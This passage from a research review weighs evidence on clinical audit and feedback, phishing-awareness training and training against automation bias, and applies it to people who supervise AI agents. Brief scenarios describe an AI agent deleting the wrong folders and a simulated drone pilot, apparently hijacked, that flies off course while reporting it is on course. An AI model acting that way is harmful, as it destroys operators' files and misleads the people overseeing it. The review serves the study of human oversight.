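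Cochrane's median effect has fallen with each edition, from 7 points in 2003 to 5 in 2006, about 4 in 2012 and 2.7 in 2025, but feedback has not necessarily become less effective. The 2025 reviewers counted every practice that a programme targeted, while Ivers and colleagues, analysing the 2012 edition's trials, used each trial's main outcome where it had one. Organisers probably put most effort into their main outcome, so counting other practices may have lowered the median. Ivers, who led the 2025 review, and Foy write that effects in the trials have, if anything, grown slightly over the past decade.

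### Which kinds of feedback work better

Reviewers have compared results across trials to look for the features of successful programmes. The table shows an analysis of trials published up to 2010 alongside the 2025 review.

| Feature | Ivers and colleagues, trials to 2010 | Cochrane, trials to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance beforehand | Larger gains | Larger gains |
| Who delivers the feedback | Larger gains if a supervisor or respected colleague does | Larger gains with a local champion whom the recipient knows |
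| Format | No clear difference between written and spoken feedback | Larger gains with interactive formats than with only written or only didactic ones |
| Repetition | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
| Advice on how to improve | Largest gains with a goal and an action plan together | Larger gains with an action plan |
| Comparison with others | Not examined | Larger gains from comparison with top performers or a benchmark, but not with the average |

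The 2025 review also found larger gains when people saw their own figures instead of their team's. It found no clear benefit from letting recipients help write the action plan.

The finding about poor performance is the most secure, and both analyses support it. The others are weaker because trials that differ in one feature usually differ in many more. Some also depend on very few trials. For example, the estimate for a goal combined with an action plan comes from only four comparisons, and in the same analysis an action plan alone did no better than no instructions. The 2025 reviewers describe their analysis as exploratory and say their conclusions need confirmation.

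The evidence on repeated feedback shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In trials up to 2010, more frequent feedback was associated with larger gains, as control theory predicts, since a doctor can easily ignore one report. But in the 2025 review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. In the antibiotic trials that Xu and colleagues reviewed, prescribing fell by 22% with monthly reports, 4% with quarterly reports and 7% with reports every six months or less often. One possible reason for these conflicting results is that organisers save repeated feedback, like long courses, for habits that are hard to change.

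The Scottish dental trial randomly assigned practices to receive different numbers of reports. Some received reports at the start and after six months, and others also received a third after nine months. Over the year, the two groups' prescribing rates differed by only 0.02%. This is good evidence that the third report added little, but the trial did not test weekly or monthly feedback.

Elouafkaoui and colleagues tested two other features in the same way. Half of the practices that received feedback also got a short summary of the national guidance on antibiotics, printed below the dentist's own graph. Their dentists prescribed 6.1% less than those who got the graph without it. Every Scottish dentist had had access to the guidance since 2008, so the advice seems to have worked better alongside the dentist's own figures. Dentists whose graph included a line for the average of all dentists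 in the area prescribed 4.3% less than those whose graph did not, although that difference could be due to chance. The direct comparisons in Cochrane's review supported showing recipients how they compare with their peers and using designs that help people identify and act on the most important problems.

### Is feedback better than education?

Cochrane's average for feedback cannot answer this question, because education accompanied feedback in 56% of the study arms (the groups that a trial compares). Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a course and a report on their prescribing, and their practice improves by 6 points more than that of doctors who got neither. The course might have produced most of the gain or none of it. If another trial gives both groups the course but only one group the report, the result shows only what feedback adds to the course. An average across both kinds of trial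 measures neither the effect of feedback alone nor the combined effect of feedback and education.

Results also differ on whether the extra components help. In the 2025 Cochrane review, programmes with more components had larger effects. Xu and colleagues found that feedback alone reduced antibiotic prescribing about as much as feedback within a larger package. Ivers and Foy think adding education to feedback is most useful when people don't know enough to act on the results. That may explain some of the difference. Schwartz and colleagues point out that doctors who overprescribe antibiotics mostly do so for reasons other than lack of knowledge, such as habit and what they think patients expect.

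A trial by Du Yan and colleagues separates the effect of feedback from that of education more clearly. They gave 45 telemedicine clinicians treatment guidelines, a presentation and an online course on respiratory infections, and randomly chose some of them to also see their own prescribing on a dashboard. According to the review *Effectiveness of work-based educational interventions for antimicrobial stewardship*, antibiotic prescribing in the group with education alone fell from 18.4% to 12.8% of patients with colds and similar infections, and from 46.8% to 35.3% of patients with bronchitis. Both rates fell further in the group that also received feedback. This is direct evidence that feedback can add to the effect of a course, though the trial was small. It can't show how much the course itself achieved, because every clinician took it. There were also signs that the improvement faded.

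Ivers and Foy describe a Kenyan trial that compared two packages for improving children's care in eight rural hospitals. The stronger package included face-to-face feedback, supervision and a local facilitator, while the weaker one included written feedback and didactic training. After 18 months, 67% of severely dehydrated children in the hospitals with the stronger package had an adequate prescription for fluids, compared with 41% in the others. The gap is large, but with only eight hospitals and so many differences between the packages, the trial cannot show which part was responsible.

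An employer choosing between a course and feedback therefore has little evidence that either is better. The case for adding feedback to a course that staff already take is stronger, particularly if the records exist and a report costs only a few dollars.

### Reminders and tailored programmes

A computer reminder appears while a clinician is making a decision, for instance when a doctor orders an antibiotic for a cold. Feedback summarises a pattern over months, and Ivers and Foy suggest that clinicians can best reflect on it when no patient is in front of them. A reminder is more useful than feedback for someone who agrees with the standard but forgets it on a busy day. But the software has to detect the situation as it arises, which is harder than counting prescriptions afterwards.

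*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* reviews attempts to reduce low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that do patients little good. Teaching combined with decision support, which includes reminders, reduced the odds of low-value care by 23% across four trials, but the interval runs from a 66% reduction to a 77% increase, and the reviewers rate the certainty as very low. Feedback reduced the odds by 18% across six trials, with an interval from a 33% reduction to no change, and they rate the certainty as low. The two estimates are too close and too uncertain to rank, and the first doesn't separate the effect of reminders from that of teaching.

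Reminders can also work alongside feedback. In a trial across 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, England, a package of quarterly reports, outreach visits and computer support reduced high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. Ivers and Foy report that the package had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which also depend on what patients do.

Tailored programmes start with why people are not following the standard. If doctors prescribe antibiotics because patients expect them, another lecture on resistant bacteria is unlikely to help, but practice at explaining a refusal might. The 2026 Cochrane review *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* covers 79 randomised trials. Tailored programmes raised the odds of recommended practice by 49% compared with untailored ones, with an interval from 26% to 75%. If clinicians followed a guideline half the time after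 an untailored programme, they would follow it about 60% of the time after a tailored one. The reviewers call this a slight improvement and rate the certainty as moderate.

Compared with no programme, tailored programmes raised the odds by 34%, a smaller gain than they showed over generic programmes. The gain over no programme should be at least as large, unless generic programmes do harm. More likely, the two results differ because they come from different trials, with different clinicians and different habits to change. The evidence still favours asking staff what gets in their way before designing a programme, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

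### What feedback needs in order to work

Feedback needs a standard that organisers can define in advance. Ivers and Foy advise against feedback where nobody can set a clear, credible and measurable standard, or where the recipient can't control the problem. Even in antibiotic prescribing, the standard is often approximate. The Scottish researchers could count prescriptions but could not tell which were inappropriate, so a dentist with unusually sick patients might have looked careless.

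A measurable standard can also distort practice. Ivers and Foy cite a study in which doctors who perform endoscopies responded to feedback by gaming their figures to appear to meet their targets. Staff may also neglect important work that nobody measures. Organisers could check for this by measuring what might get worse as well as what should improve, but few programmes do.

Each person also needs enough cases for the figures to be reliable. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics at 6% of visits in the long run, chance alone could easily put her rate anywhere from 2% to 11% in a sample of 100 visits, so she might be praised one year and warned the next without changing anything. With 800 visits, the range would narrow to roughly 4.4% to 7.6%. Schwartz and colleagues therefore excluded doctors who had seen fewer than 100 older patients in a year or written them fewer than ten antibiotic prescriptions.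 Rare events are the hardest to report back to individuals, which is a problem for giving feedback to people who supervise AI agents.

One solution is to report results for a whole team. Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments to receive quarterly control charts or to continue as usual. A control chart plots results over time and helps staff distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. The risk of a major complication or death fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments with charts. But a surgeon cannot tell from a department's chart whether her own work needs to change. In the 2025 Cochrane review, team feedback was associated with smaller gains than individual feedback.

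Finally, the data should be recent enough for people to recognise their current practice in them, which is often difficult with routine records. In a Swiss trial reported in *Antibiotic prescription monitoring and feedback in primary care in Switzerland*, processing insurance bills delayed the data by six months. The Ontario letters still had an effect, although their prescribing data ended in February 2021, 11 months before the first posting. Old data may therefore be good enough for feedback on a stable habit, but a doctor cannot use them to check whether a change she made last month is working.

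Even a timely report has no effect if nobody reads it. *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care* describes a pilot programme for asthma care in which the monthly reports reached nearly all the practices late, and most of the staff interviewed had not studied them. The few who had were positive about them, and one practice manager valued being able to see which patients had missed a review after emergency treatment.

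## What does mandatory workplace training achieve at scale?

Compulsory security training makes staff only slightly less likely to fall for phishing emails. In the most detailed experiment, teaching people who clicked on a simulated phishing email reduced clicking by about 2 percentage points, and an annual course had no visible effect. Training had no benefit in two other large experiments, and in one of them the staff who were offered it clicked more.

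In a phishing email, an attacker poses as a colleague, employer or supplier to get the reader to click on a link, open a file or type in a password. Spotting one is more like supervising an AI agent than prescribing antibiotics is, because the dangerous email arrives among hundreds of ordinary ones, looks much like them, and the reader is busy with other work. Phishing is also unusually easy to study, because many employers already send their staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks.

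### Annual courses and embedded training

Employers mostly train staff to resist phishing in two ways. One is an annual awareness course, usually online videos and quizzes that every employee must complete. The other is embedded training, in which the employer sends a fake phishing email and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page explaining the mistake and how to avoid another. The idea is that people learn best right after a mistake. Like clinical audits, embedded training gives people individual feedback, but on a single mistake instead of months of work.

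### The San Diego experiment

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied both methods among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The emails used ten lures, such as a shared document or a change to the holiday policy.

The medical centre randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page that did not mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive set of questions, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had clicked on.

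The annual course was an online module of 35 to 40 minutes, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Everyone had to take it, so there was no untrained group, and Ho and colleagues instead compared employees by how recently they had taken it. Employees who were overdue, with more than a year since their last course, clicked about as often as those who had finished it in the past month. This comparison would not detect a benefit that never wears off, but earlier studies suggest that the benefits of such courses fade within months.

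Embedded training did reduce clicks. People in the four training groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than the control group did, a difference too consistent to be chance. The table shows how the result varied across seven of the ten lures.

| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
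| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The content of the phishing email affected click rates far more than training did. Nearly a third of staff clicked on the email about holidays, whether or not they were in a training group, while fewer than one in fifty clicked on the one about a password reset. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds whose first click was on the eighth email.

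The 1.7-point figure is the effect of the whole programme, not of reading a training page. It covers everyone in the training groups, including people who had never clicked and so had never seen a page. Only about 10% of staff fell for the typical lure, so each round of emails trained few people. The control group's error page may also have made some people suspicious, which would make the measured effect of training slightly smaller.

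### Most people closed the page

Even the people who reached a training page mostly ignored it. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and more than a third had no recorded time, although software that blocks tracking may explain some of those. People completed only 24% of sessions. They were no less likely to finish a repeat session than a first one, so boredom with repeated training does not seem to be why so few were completed.

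The most encouraging result is that, among people given interactive training, the few who completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than those who completed none. If everyone finished and got the same benefit, the share of staff clicking on a lure would fall from, for example, 15% to about 12.5%.

But the employees chose whether to finish the training. Someone who patiently answers every question after a mistake is probably more careful with email anyway, so finishers might have clicked less even if the training had taught them nothing. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it determined who was offered the training, not who completed it.

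Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If finishers were just more careful people, those who finished the plain-text page should also have done better, but they did not. This is reasonable evidence, but finishing the text only required reaching the end and pressing a button, while finishing the interactive version required answering every question. The people who finished the interactive version may therefore have been more careful than those who finished the text. An employer could settle the matter by randomly choosing some staff to complete the exercise in paid time and comparing them with everyone else.

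The same caution applies to a result that makes training look harmful. Each additional plain-text session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. But only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, so those people may already have been more likely to click. The researchers adjusted for earlier clicks, which probably removes only part of this bias.

### Other large experiments

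A longer experiment gives stronger evidence of possible harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight fake emails over 15 months to each of 14,733 employees of a company working in logistics, finance and transport. Half of the employees saw a training page, which they did not have to read, if they fell for an email, for example by entering their password. That half clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of the emails sent to them), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2%).

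One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that it made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the survey, so this explanation is little more than a plausible guess.

Compulsory training has not clearly done better than no training. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The company required some to take a video course with a quiz, and others to take the same course followed by interactive exercises. A small control group received no training until the study ended. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% after the course, 10.4% after the course with exercises, and 9.8%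 with no training.

These differences are small enough to be chance. However, the control group had only 462 people, because the company had to train nearly everyone to meet its legal obligations. The margin of error is therefore nearly 3 points either way, so a benefit as large as San Diego's is still possible. Training also seemed to help people with the most convincing emails and make them do worse with easy ones, but these comparisons involve even fewer untrained people.

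*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit, and tried to separate the effect of the teaching from that of the reminder that comes with it. The researchers sent three fake emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a large company in Switzerland. Some employees who fell for one saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. People in the control group never learned that they had failed.

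Among people who fell for at least one email, 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 who saw the training page and 2 of 136 who got the warning. The training page and the warning were about equally good at stopping people from giving away their passwords, and people who got the warning clicked fewer links. Adding the training page to the warning made no clear difference.

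The researchers conclude that the value of the training lies in reminding people about phishing, and their interviews support this. Nearly all the people they spoke to had skipped the training material, and the few who had read it already knew the rules. Interviewees blamed the number of emails they had to get through. But the warning was also a threat, which the person's manager could see, and the researchers did not test a friendly reminder alone.

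Compulsory training did not clearly help people who had failed twice either, but the group used for that comparison included only about 20 such people. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting phishing also made no difference.

If training works mainly as a reminder, its frequency could explain why the results differ. The emails in the 2024 study came only weeks apart, so people might still have been on their guard when the next one arrived. In the 2022 study, they came about two months apart on average. Lain and colleagues suggest this explanation, but nobody has tested it by randomly varying the interval.

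### Why earlier studies looked better

Many earlier studies found that training worked well, but most measured something other than behaviour at work. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies of security training. Knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes improved by about 1.0 standard deviation, but behaviour improved by only 0.36, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.80. The true effect on behaviour could be anything from nothing to quite large, but it is probably well below the effect on knowledge. Prümmer adds in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, that no training method was significantly better than another.

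People in laboratory studies also have more time to train and more reason to be suspicious. Ho and colleagues mention a study in which volunteers spent 15 minutes on training, while the typical session at San Diego lasted less than 10 seconds. Volunteers sorting real emails from fake ones know that some are fake, but an employee opening a message about holidays probably isn't considering whether it is real.

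Some studies in real workplaces also found that clicking fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so they could not show why. A company that sends the email about holidays in January and the password reset in December would see clicks fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody learned anything. The US standards agency NIST has developed a scale that partly addresses this problem by rating how many visible clues a lure contains that it is fake and how well it fits the recipient's work. In Rozema and Davis's study, 7.0% of people clicked on lures rated easy and 15.0% on lures rated hard.

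Real attacks may also be getting harder to spot. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had an AI system search the web for information about each of 7,700 people and write them personalised phishing emails. These got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and personalising each email cost about three cents. Staff who pass a test that uses older phishing emails may still fall for personalised ones.

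Missing control groups can make training look worse as well as better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email and saw a training page clicked on the next email 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are generally more likely to click than others. After adjusting for this, the researchers still estimated that a click and the page that followed it together made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. Since everyone who clicked saw a page, the researchers could not compare the effect of showing a page with that of showing none.

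Even real gains from training may not last. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes a 2020 study in which people were still better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones four months after training, but not after six. Ho and colleagues cite another study in which the improvement from a single session disappeared after a month. If gains fade this quickly, staff who take an annual course would do no better than untrained staff for at least half of the year.

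### What defenders of training say

KnowBe4 sells security training and supplied San Diego's annual course. Roger Grimes, who works there, responded to the San Diego study in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, arguing that such studies do not run training as the company recommends, with training and fake emails at least once a month. He says that among customers who do, the share of people who click falls from more than 30% to under 5%. He acknowledges that he is biased.

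KnowBe4's more recent figures are similar. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports the company's analysis of 42 million fake emails, in which susceptibility at African organisations fell by 79% after a year of training. These figures cover far more people than any experiment, but they do not compare trained staff with similar untrained staff over the same period. Easier lures, careless employees leaving, or staff learning to recognise the company's tests could explain much of the fall.

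The objection about frequency has some force against the 15-month study, but less against San Diego's, which sent fake emails every month. But only the people in that study who clicked got monthly teaching, so nobody has shown that monthly training for everyone would fail. A small pilot, *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), found a better result for training tailored to each person. Average quiz scores were 93 with the tailored training, 85 with a commercial course and 82 with no training. But the tailored group had only 18 people, and earlier courses have also looked good when measured soon after training.

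Grimes is also right that no technical defence stops every attack, so some emails will always reach staff, but this does not show that training is the best way to help them. In the 15-month experiment, Lain and colleagues randomly added a short warning to some of the fake emails. People clicked on about 3.6% of emails with the warning and 10.1% of those without one, a much larger difference than any of the large experiments found for training. The company did not put the warnings on harmless emails that looked suspicious, so staff may have learned that a warning always meant trouble. Warnings would probably work less well in ordinary use, where some would be false alarms.

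### One alert colleague can protect the rest

The best argument for involving staff may be that they can report attacks. An attacker often sends the same email to many people, so one early report lets the security team block it for everyone else, even if most people miss the attack. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks.

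Lain and colleagues tested whether staff would report suspicious emails by adding a reporting button to the company's email program. About a tenth of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports led the company to 252 real phishing campaigns. About half of the 7,191 other emails they reported were harmless, but software sorted most of the reports, so the security team had to check only about 1.5 a day.

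It is less clear whether training increases reporting. In Rozema and Davis's study, 9.9% of people who took the course with exercises reported the fake email, compared with 8.9% of the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance. Hydari and colleagues found that the tendency to click again largely disappeared after people saw training pages that urged them to report suspicious emails. But each page was paired with only one fake email, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's.

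### From a stranger's email to a trusted agent

The findings about attention probably apply to people who operate AI agents. A company that makes operators open a course cannot make them think about it, and what they do learn may fade before the agent makes a serious mistake. Operators who approve dozens of actions in a morning are also under the kind of pressure that the Swiss employees blamed for their clicks. A short reminder just before a risky approval may help them more than another hour of videos, although the phishing studies did not test that.

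The size of the effect is harder to apply to operators of AI agents, who have some advantages over employees reading email. When an agent asks for approval, the operator knows to check its work, whereas a phishing email arrives without warning. Checking is also part of the operator's job, while a nurse has little reason to think about email security during a shift.

But a phishing email comes from a stranger, and a simple rule, such as never entering a password after following a link, guards against many attacks. An AI agent's operator chose the agent, gave it the work and has usually seen it do well. A course that teaches people to distrust strangers may not teach them to doubt an assistant they rely on. Stopping an agent also delays work the operator wants done, whereas ignoring a suspicious email rarely delays anything important.

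The benefits of reporting carry over best to AI agents when many people use the same one. If one operator reports that the agent deletes the wrong folders, the company can withdraw the agent's permission to delete before other operators lose files, though this would not restore the first operator's files.

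## Can people be trained not to follow a machine that is wrong?

Experiments suggest that training can make people follow a faulty machine less often, especially if they see it fail while they practise. But training has not eliminated the problem, and it mostly protects people against the kind of failure they have already met. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on how people use automated aids and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments don't support that conclusion if it means training has no effect, so teaching the operators of AI agents about the bias may still be useful.

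### Why practice alone does not help

The review covers automation bias together with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention.

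In *Misuse of automation*, published the same year, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe a feedback loop that would explain why practice fails. Each time the machine is right, people trust it a little more and check it a little less. Usually nothing goes wrong, so checking less seems justified. People who spend more hours with a reliable machine therefore learn that checking is a waste of time. If this is right, telling people that the machine makes mistakes will not help much either, because they can know this and still not check.

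*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and recommended a response. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes was not. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the average student followed 3.9 of them.

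The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it when it was wrong. Students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Training people to ignore the aid would therefore have prevented the commission errors but made them worse at the job overall.

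### Telling people about the bias

Skitka's next experiment tested whether instructions help. It used the same simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. All of them knew the aid could be wrong. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they must. They told a third group to check too, and explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and how this leads to omission and commission errors.

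The third group followed an average of 2.6 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.3 in the second group and 3.8 in the first. Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary instructions. Its advantage over ordering people to check is less certain, because crews within each group varied a lot. Students who were told about the bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions in the same session.

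Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This may be because a commission error starts with an instruction on the screen, which can remind people of what they have learned. When the aid misses something, people have to remember to look without that reminder.

Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. The warnings in Lain and colleagues' phishing experiment worked much better, but they appeared only on fake emails. A prompt on every instruction doesn't help people decide which ones need attention.

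Warnings can also lead people to check more without making better decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people to fill two jobs, each time choosing five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that misjudged three of the ten. In the first task, people warned about system errors opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. They also rated their own decisions more highly. But they chose no better than the control group, and both groups picked a little over four of the five right applicants in each task.

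The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since the maximum score was five. People who checked more tended to choose better, so the extra checking may help in harder cases. The extra confidence is more worrying, because operators asked by their company whether a course improved their decisions might say yes when it had not. Kupfer and colleagues also told some people that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it, but this did not clearly increase checking.

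Encouraging suspicion may even make people perform worse. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University in Germany, summarises two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI system. The researchers made the advice worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it. Suspicion helps only if people doubt wrong advice more than right advice, and a general warning does not help them tell the two apart.

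### Letting people see the machine fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared people who had only been warned that an automated aid could fail with people who had also seen it fail. Their 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. In a four-hour first session, the students learned to find and fix faults themselves. They then practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. Half of the students also saw it miss two of the ten faults.

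In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The groups were tiny, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap nearly disappeared when the aid missed another fault later in the test, which 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice. The first group had apparently learned as much from a single real failure as the second had from the training. The advantage of the training is that people make their first mistake in practice instead of at work.

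In the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the system more often while it seemed to be running normally (19 times a minute, compared with 14), but they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly.

Bahner's other training experiment with this simulator, also published in 2008, had the opposite result. The aid gave false diagnoses during training, and Bahner and colleagues report that students who saw these errors checked later diagnoses more carefully. But they did not look at the system more often when there was no alarm.

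If training transfers this narrowly, practising with missed alarms should not reduce commission errors, but practising with wrong diagnoses might. An experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues supports this. They gave 88 engineering students an updated version of the same simulator and told them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen a failure before followed this last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

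The early failure affected the students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. After about 20 correct diagnoses, their trust in the aid was back to its starting level, but they were still looking at 97% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. The session lasted about two hours at most, so the experiment cannot show whether the habit would last for weeks.

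This is a good result for training, and one of the researchers behind it also co-wrote the pessimistic review. So the review probably means that training cannot eliminate automation bias, which these experiments also support.

The experiment also supports the idea that attention is part of the problem. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six had not opened all the readings that would have exposed it. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The fifth student had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A company that counts how often its operators open the file list before approving a deletion would therefore miss some operators who open it without taking it in.

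Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. This is feasible with an aid that only raises alarms and diagnoses faults, but no course could stage every way an AI agent can fail. Practice in catching wrong deletions might leave the office agent's operator just as willing to trust its emails. The results come from students who used one simulator for a few hours, and experienced operators might apply what they learn to a wider or narrower range of failures.

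### Learning what to do when it fails

Someone who notices a failure also has to deal with it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, with 30 teams that used a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had two participants and a pilot they believed was an AI system, but a researcher played the part. The pilot sometimes misunderstood messages or flew at the wrong speed and height. In one mission, attackers appeared to have hijacked the pilot, which flew the drone toward an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

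Ten teams received ordinary training. Another ten received trust calibration training, which was meant to make them expect failures from the pilot without giving up on it. They heard that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and they saw it respond slowly in a practice mission. The last ten received coordination training. In their practice mission, the pilot sent and requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60, an example the researchers hoped the participants would follow.

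Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than teams with ordinary training, and they photographed targets more efficiently. People with calibration training lost less trust in the pilot after it failed, at least on a single question about trust, but they were no better at overcoming its failures. One likely reason is that participants could not fly the drone themselves, so whatever they thought of the pilot, they had to keep sending it information until it did the right thing.

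Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, such as a screen that lost its flight data, and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. Neither prediction held. The coordination result needs to be replicated, because it was unexpected and, with only ten teams in each group, could be due to chance. It is still a reason to teach operators what to do when a machine fails, as well as how much to trust it.

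### Doctors who had already taken a course

Language models may be harder to resist than a spacecraft alarm, because they can present a wrong answer fluently and give reasons for it. Qazi and colleagues tested this on 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

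Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received partly faulty advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice also reduced the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points.

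The physicians in the trial had all taken a substantial course, and they still did 14 points worse when the advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced that loss.

The faulty advice may also have misled physicians less than the comparison suggests, because those who received it were missing three pieces of good advice that the other group had. The team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives an idea of how much good advice could matter. It randomly gave some of 60 trained physicians access to a language model, while the others had conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

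If good advice raises scores by 27.5 points per case, losing it in half of the cases would lower the average score by about 14 points, even if the wrong advice misled nobody. This estimate is close to the drop in the later trial partly by luck, since the two trials involved different physicians and the model's ordinary advice was not always right. Still, because the loss of good advice could explain the 14-point drop, the drop alone is weak evidence of automation bias.

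Better evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), which compared 46 physicians' answers to the same cases with and without a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right by themselves and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 35% of the time.

In response to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that any wrong information has this effect. Their objection is fair. No group in the trial received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot show that physicians deferred to ChatGPT because it was a machine.

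The study of 46 physicians offers some support for this view, because the way the model presented its advice seemed to strongly affect whether they followed it. Physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. A citation would probably make a colleague's mistake more convincing too. If so, a course on how language models work may be less useful than practice in checking whether a cited source supports the claim.

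The earlier trial of 60 physicians is also weak evidence for training, although the researchers conclude that it shows a critical need for AI education. All of them had taken the course, so the 27.5-point difference shows the value of having the model, not of the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, which suggests that they ignored or overlooked some of its good advice. A course that made them more sceptical could have lowered their scores.

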